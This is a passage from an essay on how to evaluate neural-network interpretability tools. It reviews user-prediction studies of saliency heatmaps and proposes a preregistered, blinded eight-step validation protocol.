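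Several parts of the design guard against misleadingly high scores. The classifier was wrong on half the photographs, so participants who only recognised the animal would score about 50%. Participants saw no heatmaps while making predictions, because a heatmap can reveal the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works. Each person saw only one kind of heatmap. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, in case having something extra to look at made people pay more attention.

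In the last round, participants who had learned with Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps and 61.4% for the control group. SmoothGrad also helped, and participants who had used it predicted 78.0%. The plain gradient did not help significantly over the three rounds, but it was among the best tools in a second experiment, on telling apart two families of leaves. None of the six tools helped in a third experiment, on why a network confused kit foxes with red foxes.

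Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed with the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the network's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, a heatmap may highlight the ears of both kinds of fox without revealing whether the network used their shape or their colour. The tools helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation.

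Usefulness was only weakly related to scores on a deletion test of faithfulness, and the tools that scored best on that test were some of the least useful. Faithfulness may still matter, because deletion tests have serious faults. People can also learn a simple rule such as "snow means wolf" from a few good heatmaps even if the others are misleading, so the experiment measures what they learned from the whole set rather than how faithful each heatmap was.

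González and colleagues also had people predict a model's answers, in this case a language model's, but let them see the highlighted words while predicting. If the highlights fell on the answer itself, people could have copied it, which may account for part of the large gains from highlighting. *Pando* applies the stricter approach to language models by withholding the tool's output for the cases the agent has to predict, although the agent is another language model rather than a person.

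Cost is a weak reason not to run such studies. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more tool in one of their experiments costs about $50.

### Habits that make it harder to fool oneself

Researchers can reduce the influence of appearance by deciding in advance what would count as success. Medical researchers publicly register a trial's main outcome before it begins, so they can't switch to a more flattering one afterwards, and many psychologists now preregister their experiments too. Interpretability researchers have tried informal versions. One team that used SAE features to match items across collections decided in advance what result would make them change their paper's title. Benchmarks can help in a similar way. Mueller and colleagues keep one test set private, and Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on only 12 of their 56 models.

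Preregistration works better at the end of a project than at the beginning, because researchers often have to explore before they find something worth testing. Nanda's team limits this exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then looks for a task that could validate what it found.

Showing randomly drawn examples beside chosen ones takes almost no extra work, and Bahdanau and colleagues did it with their attention maps in 2014. This practice would matter a great deal for attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, four randomly chosen graphs would all be satisfying only about once in 256 draws, so a paper that shows only its four best graphs makes the method look much more successful than it is.

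Drug trials also keep the people who assess patients from knowing who received a placebo. Bolukbasi and colleagues likewise didn't tell their annotators which sets of sentences came from neurons. The same approach would work for heatmaps. A judge could see ten pairs of maps, each with one from a trained network and one from a copy with random weights, and try to pick the trained network's map in each pair. Someone guessing would get at least nine right about 1% of the time. Judges who can't beat chance have no basis for saying the trained network's maps look more meaningful.

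Failures are useful only if other researchers hear about them. When Nanda's team described what had gone wrong with its SAE research, one reader thanked Nanda because "Most people pivot quietly." Some psychology and medical journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. If interpretability conferences did the same, reviewers could not favour a tool because of the pictures it produces.

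### A protocol for a new tool

Researchers can combine these tests into a sequence that keeps how an explanation looks from affecting which tools are selected, whether through their own choices, reviewers and readers, benchmarks based on human expectations, or training objectives.

1. Explore freely for a limited time, and treat whatever the tool shows as a lead. Appearance can still influence every choice at this stage, so nothing found here counts as evidence.
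2. Publish a dated statement of the claim, the settings, the measure of success and the result that would refute the claim. Set aside inputs and, if possible, networks for the final tests. This stops researchers from choosing the settings that give the best-looking results.
3. Run the tool on copies of the network with random weights, compare it with a baseline that sees only the input, and have judges compare the outputs without knowing which is the control. This stops researchers from treating a clean picture as proof that the tool works.
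4. If training shaped how the output reads, change that part of the training and see whether the content changes too. Zhang and Turner did this by starting a verbalizer from false summaries, and Google's two training runs allowed a similar comparison for chain-of-thought. This checks whether the training objective rewarded text that only sounds right.
5. Test the tool on networks with known mechanisms, planted in at least two different ways. Known answers replace benchmarks that score a tool by its agreement with human expectations.
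6. Return to the ordinary network and use the explanation to predict the effects of interventions. Let someone who wants to refute the explanation choose them. Readers can then judge the tool by whether its predictions came true and not by how convincing it sounds.
7. Have people or language models use the tool to predict the network's outputs on new inputs, including its mistakes, and compare the results with the best simple method. This replaces users' ratings of how helpful an explanation seemed.
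8. Publish random examples beside the chosen ones, along with every planned result, including the failures. Reviewers and readers then see how the tool usually performs.

The result depends on what the researchers claim in step 2. If they had claimed that guided backpropagation explains why a network chose one class over another, the intervention tests would have counted against that claim, because the method's maps for two classes are often nearly the same. The tests would have been more likely to support the narrower claim that the method shows what the early and middle layers pass on.

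Few research groups could complete every step before publishing. Steps 2 and 3 take little effort for most tools, and a tool that has passed only those can still be worth publishing as a source of hypotheses to test. Researchers should not make claims about how a particular network reaches its answers until the tool has passed at least step 6.
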